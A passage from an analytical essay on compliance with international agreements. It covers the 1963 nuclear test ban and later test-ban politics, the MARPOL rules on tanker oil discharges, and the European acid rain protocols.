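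The two sides came fairly close to a test ban in the spring of 1960. They agreed in outline to ban all but small underground tests and to suspend the small ones while they studied detection together. They left the number of inspections and the length of the suspension for their leaders to settle at a summit in Paris that May. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the summit collapsed.

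The Soviet Union ended the moratorium by resuming tests on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. On 30 October it exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever. President John F. Kennedy resumed underground tests in September and atmospheric tests the following April. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. The JFK Library cites a Gallup poll from July 1961 in which Americans favoured testing by two to one.

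### The missile crisis and the smaller treaty

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. In a letter to Kennedy during the crisis, quoted in *Scientific Federal Agencies & the United States Negotiation* (2017), Khrushchev wrote that a settlement could make it easier to agree on a test ban. That December Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year, believing that an American negotiator had said two to four would be enough. The negotiator denied saying this, and the interpreter backed him up. When the Americans asked for eight to ten, Khrushchev felt cheated.

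Kennedy had privately allowed the American negotiators to accept as few as five inspections a year, so the two governments were only two or three apart. A compromise on the number might still have failed, because the governments had not agreed on how the inspections would work. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, also opposed a comprehensive ban and could have ruined its chances in the Senate.

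The governments dropped underground tests from the treaty. An explosion in the open air releases debris that winds carry across borders, where other countries can collect it, and produces a flash and sound waves that travel a long way. American acoustic sensors had picked up the first Soviet test of September 1961 almost immediately. A well-contained underground explosion produces little except a tremor that can resemble an earthquake. A ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water therefore covered the explosions that other countries could detect without sending inspectors into the Soviet Union. It also covered the tests that caused the public health problem, because the debris that revealed a violation was also the fallout.

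Eisenhower proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in April 1959, and the Americans and British offered versions of it again in 1961 and 1962. Khrushchev rejected them, insisting that a ban also cover underground tests. He changed his position on 2 July 1963, when he called in a speech in East Berlin for a ban limited to tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and finished the text in under two weeks. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August.

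Members may still test underground if no radioactive debris leaves their territory. They may also withdraw if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject threaten their supreme interests, a clause the White House needed to win over the Senate. The Joint Chiefs supported the treaty on four conditions: a vigorous underground testing programme, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests, and better monitoring of other countries. The United States maintained that readiness until 1993, at a cost of at least $1.6 billion.

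These terms made the treaty nearly self-enforcing. If the Soviet Union had resumed atmospheric tests, the United States could have done the same and would probably have wanted to, as it had in 1962. Each government could take back what it had given up, which had not been true of most of the concessions in the Baruch Plan.

### Did baby teeth persuade Kennedy?

A popular version of this history credits the children of St. Louis with the test ban. The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014) says the survey "ultimately persuaded" Kennedy to sign. Other accounts add that Kennedy phoned the Reiss home and that the Reisses' son Eric answered. The Week's *Louise Reiss, 1920–2011* dates the call to 1961, but UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity* dates it to the spring of 1962.

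Kennedy may well have made the call, but he had supported a test ban since 1956, two years before the survey began. If he phoned in 1961, the conversation did not prevent the atmospheric tests of April 1962. Eisenhower announced his moratorium four months before the St. Louis committee adopted the project and almost three years before its laboratory opened, so the Missouri Encyclopedia's suggestion that the survey probably helped bring about the moratorium is even weaker.

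Alvarez and Mangano make the narrower claim that the survey played a role in the treaty's ratification, which is easier to accept. Louise's husband, the elder Eric Reiss, who was also a physician, presented the results to the Senate in 1963 in support of the treaty. Even if the president needed no persuading, the survey gave senators and newspapers a simple, local example of the effects of testing.

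The declassified documents emphasise other motives. Burr and Montford's account and document summaries do not mention baby teeth. Kennedy's advisers talked a great deal about proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. In March 1963 Kennedy warned publicly that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. The administration worried most about China, and officials hoped a treaty would press it to stop its programme, or at least isolate it if it carried on. They also thought the United States was ahead in weapons design and that a ban would help preserve its lead.

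Khrushchev had similar reasons. The Soviet government feared a nuclear-armed West Germany, and its alliance with China was breaking down. Averell Harriman, who led the American team in Moscow, believed that Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty to isolate the Chinese. Harriman also had instructions to find out whether the Soviet Union might take joint action against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

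In *Looking Back*, the historian Lawrence Wittner makes the case for the movement. His best evidence concerns Cousins, the co-founder of SANE, who carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev. In April 1963 Cousins spent six hours with Khrushchev and persuaded him that the quarrel over inspections was an honest misunderstanding. Cousins then urged Kennedy to give a major speech on peace and wrote a draft that Kennedy's speechwriter used. Kennedy gave the speech at American University on 10 June, and Khrushchev called it the best by an American president since Roosevelt. Arthur Schlesinger, a White House aide, thought that the State Department would never have proposed such a speech.

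Cousins was useful partly because Kennedy already wanted a treaty and needed a messenger whom Khrushchev might trust. The evidence for the wider movement's influence is less dramatic but more plentiful. Burr and Montford's documents repeatedly show officials worrying about opinion abroad. In 1958 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked whether refining nuclear weapons was worth the country's "moral isolation". According to Wittner's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World*, Eisenhower told weapons scientists that the country could not let itself be "crucified on a cross of atoms". In Moscow, Khrushchev told the Western negotiators that a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water would meet the demands of world opinion. Some of that opinion came from allied and neutral governments rather than campaigners, but those governments were often responding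 to alarm among their own citizens.

Robinson also cites Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, who later credited Women Strike for Peace, SANE and Pauling, rather than the government's arms controllers, with persuading Kennedy to support the treaty. Since Kennedy had supported a ban for years, Wiesner's comment makes more sense as an explanation of why Kennedy kept pursuing one despite the Joint Chiefs' objections.

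The movement probably made a test ban politically worthwhile, and it helped to win the Senate vote of 80 to 19 in September. It explains much less about why the treaty came in 1963, since American campaigners had been active for years while Khrushchev rejected the limited ban. The missile crisis and the Soviet quarrel with China are better explanations for his change of mind, although the evidence about Soviet motives comes largely from what American officials believed at the time. The campaigners also did not get the comprehensive ban that most of them wanted.

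### What happened to the fallout, the tests and the movement

The treaty entered into force on 10 October 1963, and the Norwegian Nobel Committee chose that day to announce Pauling's Peace Prize. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in the atmosphere and never resumed. More than a hundred countries eventually signed. France and China refused to sign because they regarded the treaty as superpower hypocrisy. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and carried out another 22 atmospheric tests up to 1980, by Burr and Montford's count. France carried out dozens over the South Pacific until the mid-1970s.

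Fallout declined after the treaty even though some countries did not join, because those that did had produced most of it. Mangano reports that studies of baby teeth in six European countries found that strontium-90 rose sharply during the testing years and fell sharply after the treaty took effect. The director of the work at the St. Louis laboratory estimated that if testing had continued at the 1962 rate until the end of 1965, strontium-90 in the city's one-year-olds would have reached a hundred times its earlier level.

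That estimate assumes testing would have continued at the 1962 rate, which is doubtful because both superpowers had been catching up after the moratorium. They might also have stopped again without a treaty. But the moratorium had ended as soon as one government wanted to test, and in April 1963 the Joint Chiefs were still asking for tests "in all environments". The treaty stopped tests that powerful officials wanted to hold, so the selection effect cannot account for much of its success.

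The treaty did far less to slow the arms race. The superpowers moved their tests underground, which cost more but still allowed them to develop new weapons. About three-quarters of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 have taken place underground. The treaty's effect on proliferation is harder to judge. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared, but his arms control agency thought a test ban alone would not be much of an obstacle. It hoped a ban would make other measures easier, and most governments did join a separate treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons from 1968.

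The movement lost its most persuasive issue. Wittner argues that public pressure to stop testing declined once fallout was no longer a major concern. Women Strike for Peace turned mainly to the Vietnam War. Governments had removed the part of the problem that affected people's food, and the rest mattered mostly to specialists. A later generation of campaigners won a treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017, though no nuclear-armed country has joined it.

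### The comprehensive ban of 1996

Governments returned to the question of banning underground tests, which the 1963 treaty had allowed, at the end of the Cold War. The Soviet Union held its last test in 1990 and the United States in 1992. Negotiators in Geneva then drafted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear explosions everywhere, including underground. The negotiations required consensus, so India was able to block the text. Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, where a majority vote was enough, and the Assembly adopted it in September 1996.

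The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force. It requires ratification by 44 named states, chosen because they had nuclear reactors, and any one of them can block it. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* reports that 179 countries had ratified by August 2026, but nine of the 44 were not among them. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023 to match the position of the United States, whose Senate had rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48 in 1999. Under an ordinary threshold, such as any 44 ratifications, the treaty would have entered into force long ago, but without several of the countries most likely to test.

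Most countries behave as if the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty were in force. There have been fewer than a dozen nuclear tests since 1996, six of them by North Korea, according to AP. The treaty organisation already runs most of a monitoring network larger than the one the Geneva experts imagined. Its head, Robert Floyd, said in a November 2026 interview with the Russian journalist Elena Chernenko, *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*, that more than 90 percent of the planned 337 facilities were ready. Russia hosts 32 of them and still supplies data, although it has revoked its ratification. About 250 experts were then rehearsing an on-site inspection in Namibia, but the organisation cannot carry out a real one until the treaty enters into force.

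This gap matters for very small explosions. Earlier in 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a low-yield nuclear test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. *The CTBT at 30* (Kimball, Arms Control Association, 2026) describes the available seismic data as inconclusive, and China denies testing. Latter's argument about muffled explosions is also still relevant. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports on an American experiment that used conventional explosives to learn how to recognise a muffled test.

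In late 2025 President Donald Trump accused Russia and China of testing nuclear weapons and ordered the Pentagon to start testing them "on an equal basis". Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, noted that the order was unclear, since the Energy Department, not the Pentagon, is responsible for testing warheads and already tests them in many ways without a nuclear explosion. Russia replied that it would resume tests only if the United States did so first. Neither country had announced a nuclear explosion by mid-November 2026, when a Russian envoy said it would be "too optimistic" to rule out a return to testing (Panamericana, *Rusia lanza advertencia sobre el reinicio de pruebas nucleares*).

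Some current proposals return to on-site inspection, the question that divided Kennedy and Khrushchev. Kimball wants the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary checks at their former test sites until the treaty takes effect. In October, Atwood and Winkie reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026) that the Trump administration was pressing China to exchange visits to nuclear sites. The following month Trump met Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no arms control talks.

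## Oil discharged from tankers, 1954–1978

The 1963 test ban left out underground explosions because other countries could not reliably detect them. Governments trying to keep oil out of the sea had a similar problem, because a tanker could empty its dirty tanks hundreds of miles from anyone who might notice. Their first treaty limited what ships could discharge, but many captains ignored it. In the 1970s governments added rules about the equipment a tanker had to carry, and nearly every owner obeyed.

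### Why tankers dumped oil

An empty tanker floats too high to sail safely, so after delivering its cargo it takes on seawater as ballast. Until the 1950s tankers carried this water in their cargo tanks and washed the other tanks with more seawater. Oil clinging to the tank walls mixed with the water, and the captain pumped the mixture overboard before reaching port.

*International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (Mitchell 1995) estimates that about 0.4 percent of a tanker's cargo, or 400 tons on an average voyage, was left in the tanks. Dumping this oil at sea was the cheapest way to get rid of it, and tankers discharged a million tons or more a year, about twice as much as accidents released. The oil could drift a long way, and it killed seabirds and fouled beaches, though scientists disagreed about whether it did much harm to fish and other marine life. Countries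 that worried about their coasts had little power over foreign ships, and the countries with large fleets were not much interested in stopping the practice.

### The 1954 convention

British bird protection societies had complained about oiled seabirds since the 1920s. In March 1952 James Callaghan, a member of Parliament and future prime minister, formed a committee that brought together environmental groups, seaside resorts, coastal communities and the shipping industry. The committee, now called ACOPS, says in its *History* that Callaghan wanted to ban all discharges of waste oil and persuaded the transport minister, Alan Lennox-Boyd, to organise a conference in 1953. That December, Lennox-Boyd told Callaghan in Parliament that invitations to a further conference were on their way to other maritime countries (Hansard, 1953).

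The conference met in London in April 1954 and produced the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution of the Sea by Oil. Britain had wanted to restrict discharges throughout the ocean. Germany, the Netherlands, the United States and other countries thought regulation unnecessary or bad for their shipping, so the delegates settled for limiting discharges within 50 miles of a coast to 100 parts of oil per million parts of water. The convention took effect in July 1958, and a 1962 amendment applied the same limit to new tankers wherever they sailed. *What life was like before MARPOL*, a trade-press column in Baird Maritime, describes the convention as well-meaning but largely ineffective.

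### The Torrey Canyon and the American threat

On 18 March 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off the south-west tip of England with 119,328 tons of crude oil aboard. Limits on deliberate discharges would not have prevented the wreck, but it served as a warning about oil pollution in general. The wreck and growing environmental concern in the United States increased the pressure for stricter rules on dumping.

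Oil companies had already seen the 1962 amendment as a sign that governments might soon make them buy expensive equipment. Shell promoted a cheaper method called load on top. The crew collected the oily water in one tank, let the oil float to the surface, drained off most of the water below it, and loaded the next cargo on top of what remained. This saved oil, but the drained water usually exceeded the limit of 100 parts of oil per million, so the companies wanted governments to rewrite it.

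Governments unanimously adopted new limits on discharges in 1969. Near coasts, tankers could not discharge oil that left a visible trace. Farther out, a tanker could release up to 60 litres of oil per mile, and no more than one fifteen-thousandth of its cargo capacity over the whole voyage. A ship that carried 100,000 tons and had 400 tons left in its tanks could therefore discharge less than 7 tons. These limits did not take effect until 1978.

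By then the United States had replaced Britain as the main advocate of stricter rules. *Intentional Oil Pollution* (Mitchell, 1993) attributes the stronger agreements that followed to American power, a firmer American commitment to the environment, and more than a decade of experience with failed policies. American officials doubted that anyone could enforce discharge limits. In 1972 Congress passed legislation that threatened to require special equipment on every tanker entering an American port, whatever other countries decided.

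Segregated ballast tanks were the most important equipment for reducing dumping. They have their own pipes and never hold oil, so the ballast water stays clean. In 1973 a conference in London adopted the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships, known as MARPOL, which required these tanks on tankers over 70,000 tons built in 1980 or later. Oil companies came to accept this because they expected separate American rules to be worse, and many shipping countries wanted to avoid an even costlier requirement for double bottoms. The requirement passed by 30 votes to 7, opposed by France and Japan, which built ships, and by five countries with many independent tanker owners.

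Only three states had ratified MARPOL when governments met again in 1978. After a series of tanker accidents in the United States, President Jimmy Carter had proposed requiring segregated tanks on existing ships as well as new ones, and was again threatening to act alone. Converting a ship would reduce its cargo capacity by about 15 percent. Greece, Norway and Sweden, whose owners had scores of idle tankers, liked the idea because the world would then need more ships to carry the same oil. Most other countries thought it far too expensive.

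The oil industry offered crude oil washing as an alternative to segregated tanks. While a tanker unloads, machines spray the tank walls with some of the cargo, which dissolves the clinging oil so that the crew can deliver it with the rest. Under the compromise, existing large tankers needed either crude oil washing or segregated tanks by 1985, and large tankers built after 1982 needed both. A protocol combined these terms with the 1973 treaty, and the oil rules entered into force on 2 October 1983.

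### Mitchell's comparison

MARPOL kept the 1969 discharge limits alongside the new equipment rules, which created something close to a natural experiment. *Regime design matters* (Mitchell 1994) compared how well tankers obeyed each kind of rule. Because the industry, the countries and the period were the same, differences in national power or general concern for the environment could not easily explain a difference in compliance.

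| | Discharge limits | Equipment rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether to comply | The captain, on every voyage | The owner, when buying or refitting the ship |
| Chances to break the rule, for a ship making ten trips a year for 30 years | 300 | 1 |
| Effect on costs | Load on top could save an oil company almost $15,000 a trip | Segregated tanks added about $5 million to the price of a ship and $1,500 to each voyage |
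| Support when adopted | Unanimous in 1969 | 30 votes to 7 in 1973 |
| Where officials can find a violation | At sea, or in the port where the ship next loads | In any port |
| Typical penalty | A fine, never more than $7,000 on average | Detention, at several thousand dollars a day |

Cost and political support both favored the discharge limits, so they should have achieved higher compliance than the requirement for segregated tanks. One analyst predicted in 1978 that compliance with the tank requirement would be "negligible".

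Oil company surveys from 1972 to 1977 found that the companies' own tankers discharged on average at least three times the upcoming limit. Independent tankers, about two-thirds of the fleet, discharged roughly thirty times the limit. Mitchell checked compliance with the equipment rules using a register of large tankers in service at the end of 1991. Of those built before 1980, 94 percent had segregated tanks or crude oil washing, as required. Of those built from 1980 to 1982, 98 percent had the required segregated tanks, and 98 percent of newer ships had both segregated tanks and crude oil washing. Ships from countries that had opposed the rules also complied.

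The evidence on discharges is weaker than the evidence on equipment. The surveys stopped a year before the total limit became binding, so they don't show how many ships broke it. But to comply, independent tankers would have had to cut their discharges by about 97 percent almost at once, which suggests that many did not. Later oil slicks, dead seabirds and admissions by the independent owners' representatives suggest the same. Studies for the US National Academy of Sciences assumed that half the fleet was violating the limit in 1981, and 15 to 20 percent in 1989. Even 15 percent is well above the share of ships without the required equipment.

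### Why owners obeyed the more expensive rule

An aerial photograph of an oil slick might not show which ship had left it. Even when officials had a suspect, they had to show how much oil was in the water. The limit on total discharges seemed easier to enforce, because a tanker that arrived to load with perfectly clean tanks had almost certainly dumped its waste. But the tanks had to be inspected in oil-exporting countries, where a strict port risked losing business to its neighbours. An industry representative whom Mitchell interviewed knew of no prosecution under this rule.

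The flag state, the country where the ship was registered, decided whether to prosecute violations on the high seas. Flag states earned registration fees, and owners could re-register their ships in a less strict country. Fewer than 15 percent of the cases that other governments referred to flag states ended in a fine. Between 1983 and 1990, coastal states fined fewer than a third of the violators they detected in their own waters. At those rates, a captain whom a coastal state had caught faced an expected fine of at most about $2,300.

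Breaking the equipment rules required help from other businesses. An owner who wanted a tanker without segregated tanks had to find a shipyard to build it, an insurer to cover it, and a classification society to approve it. Classification societies are private organisations that inspect ships and give insurers the information they need to set prices. They already checked ships for other purposes, so the new rules added little work. A society that approved illegal ships would also have damaged its own reputation. John Foxwell of Shell said that tankers "cannot get insurance without certification, and can't get certification without compliance".

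MARPOL also let port states, the countries whose harbours a ship visits, check the ship's pollution certificate and detain the ship if the equipment was missing. This gave enforcement powers to oil-importing countries, whose voters cared about clean coasts. In 1982 the maritime authorities of fourteen European countries agreed to inspect a quarter of the ships that entered their ports each year. The inspections covered the new certificates, even though some of these countries' governments had voted against segregated tanks. Because the ships came to them, the inspectors did not need access to another country's territory, which had been a major obstacle in the test ban talks.

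Few countries ever detained a tanker, and those that did started only after MARPOL took effect in 1983. The rules worked mostly by preventing violations before a ship sailed, since owners did not build illegal tankers to test whether anyone would object. Because everyone could check the equipment, honest owners were also reassured that their competitors were paying the same costs. The broader principle is to regulate the point at which a violation is easiest to see and someone has both the power and a reason to stop it. Some people now want to apply this principle to AI chips and data centres.

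### Oil prices and American power

Rising oil prices explain part of the decline in discharges. After 1973 each ton of recovered oil was worth more, and oil companies usually owned the cargo their tankers carried. Independent owners were paid for the oil they loaded, not the oil they delivered, so they gained little from saving it. Oil company tankers therefore reduced their discharges sooner and by more than independent tankers did. Crude oil washing also paid for itself, saving about $9,000 a voyage, and many oil companies installed it years before the deadline.

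An owner who only wanted to save oil could have used load on top, which needed no new equipment. Yet independent owners also installed crude oil washing, so Mitchell concludes that both prices and the treaty contributed. The case for the treaty's influence is much clearer for segregated tanks, which added to the cost of every voyage without saving any money.

The tanker rules are also a good counterexample to a common criticism of treaties. *International Law and International Relations* (Simmons and Steinberg, 2007) reprints Mitchell's article alongside one by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, who argue that compliance is often high only because states choose treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. This selection effect cannot explain why owners spent millions of dollars on tanks they did not want.

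The United States probably could not have achieved the same result alone. Its threats explain why governments adopted the equipment rules, but it bought less than 20 percent of the world's oil imports and registered less than 7 percent of its tankers. Mitchell argues that under a purely American rule, owners would have equipped enough ships to serve American ports and left the rest unequipped. That seems right for most of the fleet, although some owners might have equipped more ships to keep the option of trading with the United States or to protect their resale value.

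The equipment rules may also have cost more than the cleaner sea was worth, as Mitchell acknowledges. Discharge limits would have been cheaper if captains had obeyed them. Equipment rules also require something visible to regulate, and protecting wildlife, for example, is rarely a matter of installing a device. Mitchell (2006), in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, warns that a treaty design that works for one problem may fail for another. It is easier to police a few factories than millions of people who might trade in endangered species. Tankers were a favourable case because a small number of shipyards and classification societies dealt with nearly all of them, and every tanker needed a port. By contrast, a government building a weapon on its own territory does not need a foreign insurer's approval.

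### Oil in the sea since the 1980s

Tankers now discharge far less cargo oil than they did in the 1970s. The National Research Council's *Oil in the Sea III* (2003) estimated the worldwide total at about 36,400 tonnes a year in the late 1990s, compared with a million or more before MARPOL. The report calculated this figure by assuming compliance rates of 90 to 99 percent, depending on ship size. The few ships assumed to break the rules account for about 80 percent of the oil, and full compliance would cut the total to 7,400 tonnes a year.

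The same calculation shows that equipment reduces discharges even when a crew cheats. The National Research Council assumed that a crude oil tanker with segregated tanks or a double hull would discharge 38 tonnes a year if its crew bypassed the monitoring system. Its figures imply about 500 tonnes for an older tanker without segregated tanks.

Accidental spills have also become much rarer. ITOPF (2026), an organisation that advises on tanker spills, recorded six spills of 7 tonnes or more in 2025, which released about 4,000 tonnes of oil, down from 10,000 in 2024. Such spills have fallen by more than 90 percent since the 1970s but have changed little in the past decade, according to Maritime Cyprus' *ITOPF worldwide oil tanker spill statistics 2025* (2026). The count excludes spills caused by acts of war. In North American waters, the National Academies' *Oil in the Sea IV* (2022) found that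 oil from transport fell from about 9,200 tonnes a year in the 1990s to about 820 in the 2010s. Most of this oil came from spills, and the later estimate assumes that ships obeyed the rules on routine discharges.

The campaign group Seas At Risk's *The State of Shipping and Oceans* (2023) attributes 90 percent of the oil that ships discharge to illegal dumping of waste from routine operations, and reports that prosecutions are rare and penalties negligible. Segregated ballast tanks do not prevent discharges of oily waste from a ship's engine room. Ships carry separators and monitors for that waste, but a crew can bypass them at sea, so enforcement depends on catching individual discharges.

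A newer problem is the fleet of ageing tankers that carries oil from countries under sanctions, especially Russia since 2022. Many of these ships change flags often, sail without cover from the established insurers, and avoid ports where inspectors might detain them. Their owners can therefore escape much of the system that made the equipment rules work. Most of the ships were built long after 1982 and already have segregated tanks, which an owner has no reason to remove. The more serious dangers are poor maintenance, which makes an accident more likely, and doubtful insurance, which leaves coastal countries less certain that anyone will pay for the damage.

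## Acid rain in Europe and North America

Smoke from British and German power stations was killing fish in Norwegian and Swedish lakes. Norway and Sweden lacked the leverage of a country with oil on its beaches, which could detain a badly equipped tanker the next time it came into port. They had to persuade other governments to spend large sums to prevent damage that mostly happened in other countries, and for about fifteen years they made little progress.

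### From the chimney to the lake

The sulphur in coal and oil forms sulphur dioxide when it burns, and this gas slowly turns into sulphuric acid in the air. *Transboundary Air Pollution in Europe*, by Wetstone and Rosencranz, describes how the acid comes down in rain and snow, or as dry particles, hundreds or even thousands of miles from its source. Nitrogen oxides from engines and power stations add nitric acid.

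The harm acid rain does depends on the ground where it falls. Soil rich in lime neutralises the acid, but much of Scandinavia and eastern Canada has thin soil over hard rock such as granite. There the acid washes aluminium out of the soil and into the lakes, where it poisons fish. Towns built taller chimneys, which cleared the air nearby but sent more of the sulphur abroad.

In the ten-country example, every country gained if all ten made cuts. Acid rain was different because the wind over north-west Europe blows mostly from the south and west. Britain sent a good deal of sulphur to Norway and got hardly any back. If both had cut their emissions, Norway would have gained, but Britain would have paid for expensive equipment and gained little.

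### Swedish chemistry and Soviet diplomacy

The English chemist Robert Angus Smith described acid rain around Manchester in 1852, but almost nobody noticed. *Acid rain and air pollution* (Grennfelt, Engleryd et al., 2019) dates the political history from October 1967, when the Swedish scientist Svante Odén published a newspaper article that called the problem chemical warfare among the nations of Europe. Odén used readings from a network of stations that Swedish researchers had set up in 1947 to measure how much the rain fertilised crops. The readings showed that rain had become much more acidic within a decade.

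Sweden took the matter to the OECD, an organisation of mostly Western industrial countries, where delegates replied that sulphur dioxide was a local problem. The Swedish delegate, Göran Persson, changed their minds by pointing out that radioactivity from Chinese bomb tests had already travelled between continents. Eleven countries then joined a study that combined emission figures, air measurements and models of the wind. It produced tables showing how much of each country's sulphur landed in every other country, known as blame matrices. By 1977 the OECD had concluded that emissions from elsewhere in Europe measurably affected the air in every European country.

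Eastern Europe also burned a lot of coal, so an agreement among Western countries alone would have left out much of the sulphur. *Clearing the Air* (Sliggers and Kakebeeke, 2004) collects participants' memories of the negotiations that followed. One of them, the Soviet official Valentin Sokolovsky, explains that Moscow wanted a high-level European conference as part of détente, the easing of tension between the two blocs in the 1970s, but Western governments dismissed the idea as propaganda. Soviet experts searched the papers of earlier conferences for a subject the West would find hard to refuse, and settled on acid rain. They also estimated that the European part of the Soviet Union received several times more acid from the west than it sent there.

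In 1978 Norway's environment minister, Gro Harlem Brundtland, visited Moscow, and the two governments agreed to work together. Norway made the formal proposal because Western countries distrusted Soviet proposals. The talks took place in the UN Economic Commission for Europe, which had members from both blocs, including the United States and Canada. Britain doubted that the acid travelled so far, while France and West Germany said that few countries cared. At the end of 1978 the first results from EMEP, a new European monitoring programme, made the British position hard to defend.

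Governments signed the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution in Geneva in November 1979. Byrne (2015) explains in *The 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution* that its drafters left out targets, deadlines and enforcement to bring in the polluting states. Members promised only to "endeavour to limit" air pollution and to reduce it gradually "as far as possible". They also agreed to share information and continue monitoring. Climate negotiators later began with the same kind of framework convention.

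Soviet secrecy had obstructed the Baruch Plan and the test ban, and it nearly obstructed even the monitoring of acid rain. EMEP's models needed a map of emissions, and a map of Soviet emissions would have shown where Soviet industry was. The Soviet Union instead offered its national total and its own calculations of how much sulphur crossed its western border. This was acceptable because scientists in Oslo could compare the Soviet calculations with their own, and other countries could measure the pollution from outside the Soviet Union, as they could with fallout.

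### Dying forests and the 30 percent target

In June 1983 Norway, Sweden and Finland proposed that every member cut its sulphur emissions by 30 percent from their 1980 level by 1993. When they made the proposal, they already had an unexpected ally in West Germany.

In 1980 the German soil scientist Bernhard Ulrich warned that sulphur was changing forest soils and threatening the trees. Magazines filled with photographs of dying forests, and in late 1982 a government report found pollution damage in nearly 8 percent of West Germany's forest. The government now believed that cutting sulphur would benefit West Germany itself. Dieter Jost, a West German delegate, dates the change of policy to 1982. His date is more plausible than Sokolovsky's memory of the Green party attacking the government in parliament over forests during the talks of the late 1970s, because the Greens won their first seats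 there in 1983.

The evidence that acid rain damaged forests was weaker than the evidence that it harmed fish, which had not persuaded the West German government to act. Grennfelt and colleagues write that the alarms about forests were often exaggerated. Surveys found trees with thinning crowns, but researchers struggled to show that acid was the main cause. By 1980, a large Norwegian research programme had confirmed the damage to fish but found no significant evidence of damage to Norway's forests.

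West Germany also offered a remedy, flue gas desulphurisation, which can remove 80 to 95 percent of the sulphur dioxide from a power station's smoke. In March 1984 Canada and nine West European countries formed a group that became known as the 30% Club, whose members pledged to cut sulphur emissions by 30 percent without waiting for a treaty. West Germany hosted a larger conference in Munich that June. Jost recalls that officials there concluded in one afternoon and evening that fitting the equipment to power stations would give most countries a 30 percent cut. They did not work out how much sulphur the lakes or forests could tolerate.

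Twenty-one countries signed the resulting Helsinki Protocol in July 1985. It required them to cut by at least 30 percent either their emissions or the amount that crossed their borders. The Soviet Union found this easy to accept. Sokolovsky writes that it already planned to cut emissions in its European territory by at least 43 percent over the same period, mainly by replacing coal and oil with natural gas. It had considered desulphurisation equipment for a large power station at Ryazan and rejected it as too expensive.

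Britain, Poland and Spain refused to sign the 1985 Helsinki Protocol, and the United States also stayed out. Wettestad calculates in *Acid Lessons?* (1996) that the three European countries produced about 23 percent of Europe's sulphur emissions in 1980. All the parties met the protocol's target for cutting sulphur emissions, and together they cut them by about 48 percent by 1993. In much of Eastern Europe, however, large cuts came only after the communist governments fell and heavy industry collapsed. East Germany's emissions were still above their 1980 level in 1989. Britain had cut its emissions by 37 percent without joining.

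### Critical loads and the RAINS model

A tonne of sulphur does more harm to a Norwegian lake than to a lime-rich field, so equal percentage cuts were a crude way to protect nature. In 1988 the convention's members decided to base their next sulphur agreement on critical loads. A critical load is the largest amount of a pollutant that scientists think an ecosystem can receive without significant harm. For lakes, they usually estimated how much acid the water could neutralise before aluminium threatened the fish. For forests, they compared aluminium with calcium in the soil water. Each country mapped its own critical loads, using manuals that the Netherlands had prepared.

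The maps showed where deposition was too high but not which countries should cut their emissions. To help decide this, governments used RAINS, a computer model from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research centre near Vienna that Eastern and Western countries had founded together. The model combined each country's emissions with wind patterns, critical loads and the cost of further cuts. It could then search for the cheapest cuts that would achieve a given level of protection.

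Suppose three countries together deposit 100 tonnes of sulphur a year on a lake district with a critical load of 50 tonnes. Their governments agree to close 60 percent of the gap, so deposition must fall by 30 tonnes. Country A can cut no more than 80 tonnes at the price shown.

| | Country A | Country B | Country C | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions, in tonnes | 200 | 200 | 400 | |
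| Share that lands on the lakes | 30% | 10% | 5% | |
| Cost of cutting a tonne | $600 | $300 | $250 | |
| Cost of keeping a tonne off the lakes | $2,000 | $3,000 | $5,000 | |
| Equal cuts of 30 percent, in tonnes | 60 | 60 | 120 | $84,000 |
| Cheapest plan, in tonnes | 80 | 60 | 0 | $66,000 |

Both plans keep 30 tonnes off the lakes. Country C emits the most and can cut a tonne for the least money, but it would have to cut 20 tonnes to keep one off the lakes. The cheapest plan starts with Country A, where a tonne costs more to cut but protects the lakes six times as well as a tonne cut in Country C, and then moves to Country B. RAINS made this kind of comparison for all of Europe at once, with each further tonne costing more as a country cut more.

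The second sulphur protocol, signed in Oslo in June 1994, gave each country a different limit. Germany promised to cut its emissions by 87 percent and Greece by 4 percent (Patt, *Transboundary air pollution*). Cost still shaped the limits, as the modellers left out the most sensitive 5 percent of ecosystems in each square of the map, and governments then agreed to close only 60 percent of the remaining gap to the critical loads. Britain joined this time and promised an 80 percent cut by 2010. Wettestad estimated that even this would leave British emissions about 50 percent above the level the critical loads required.

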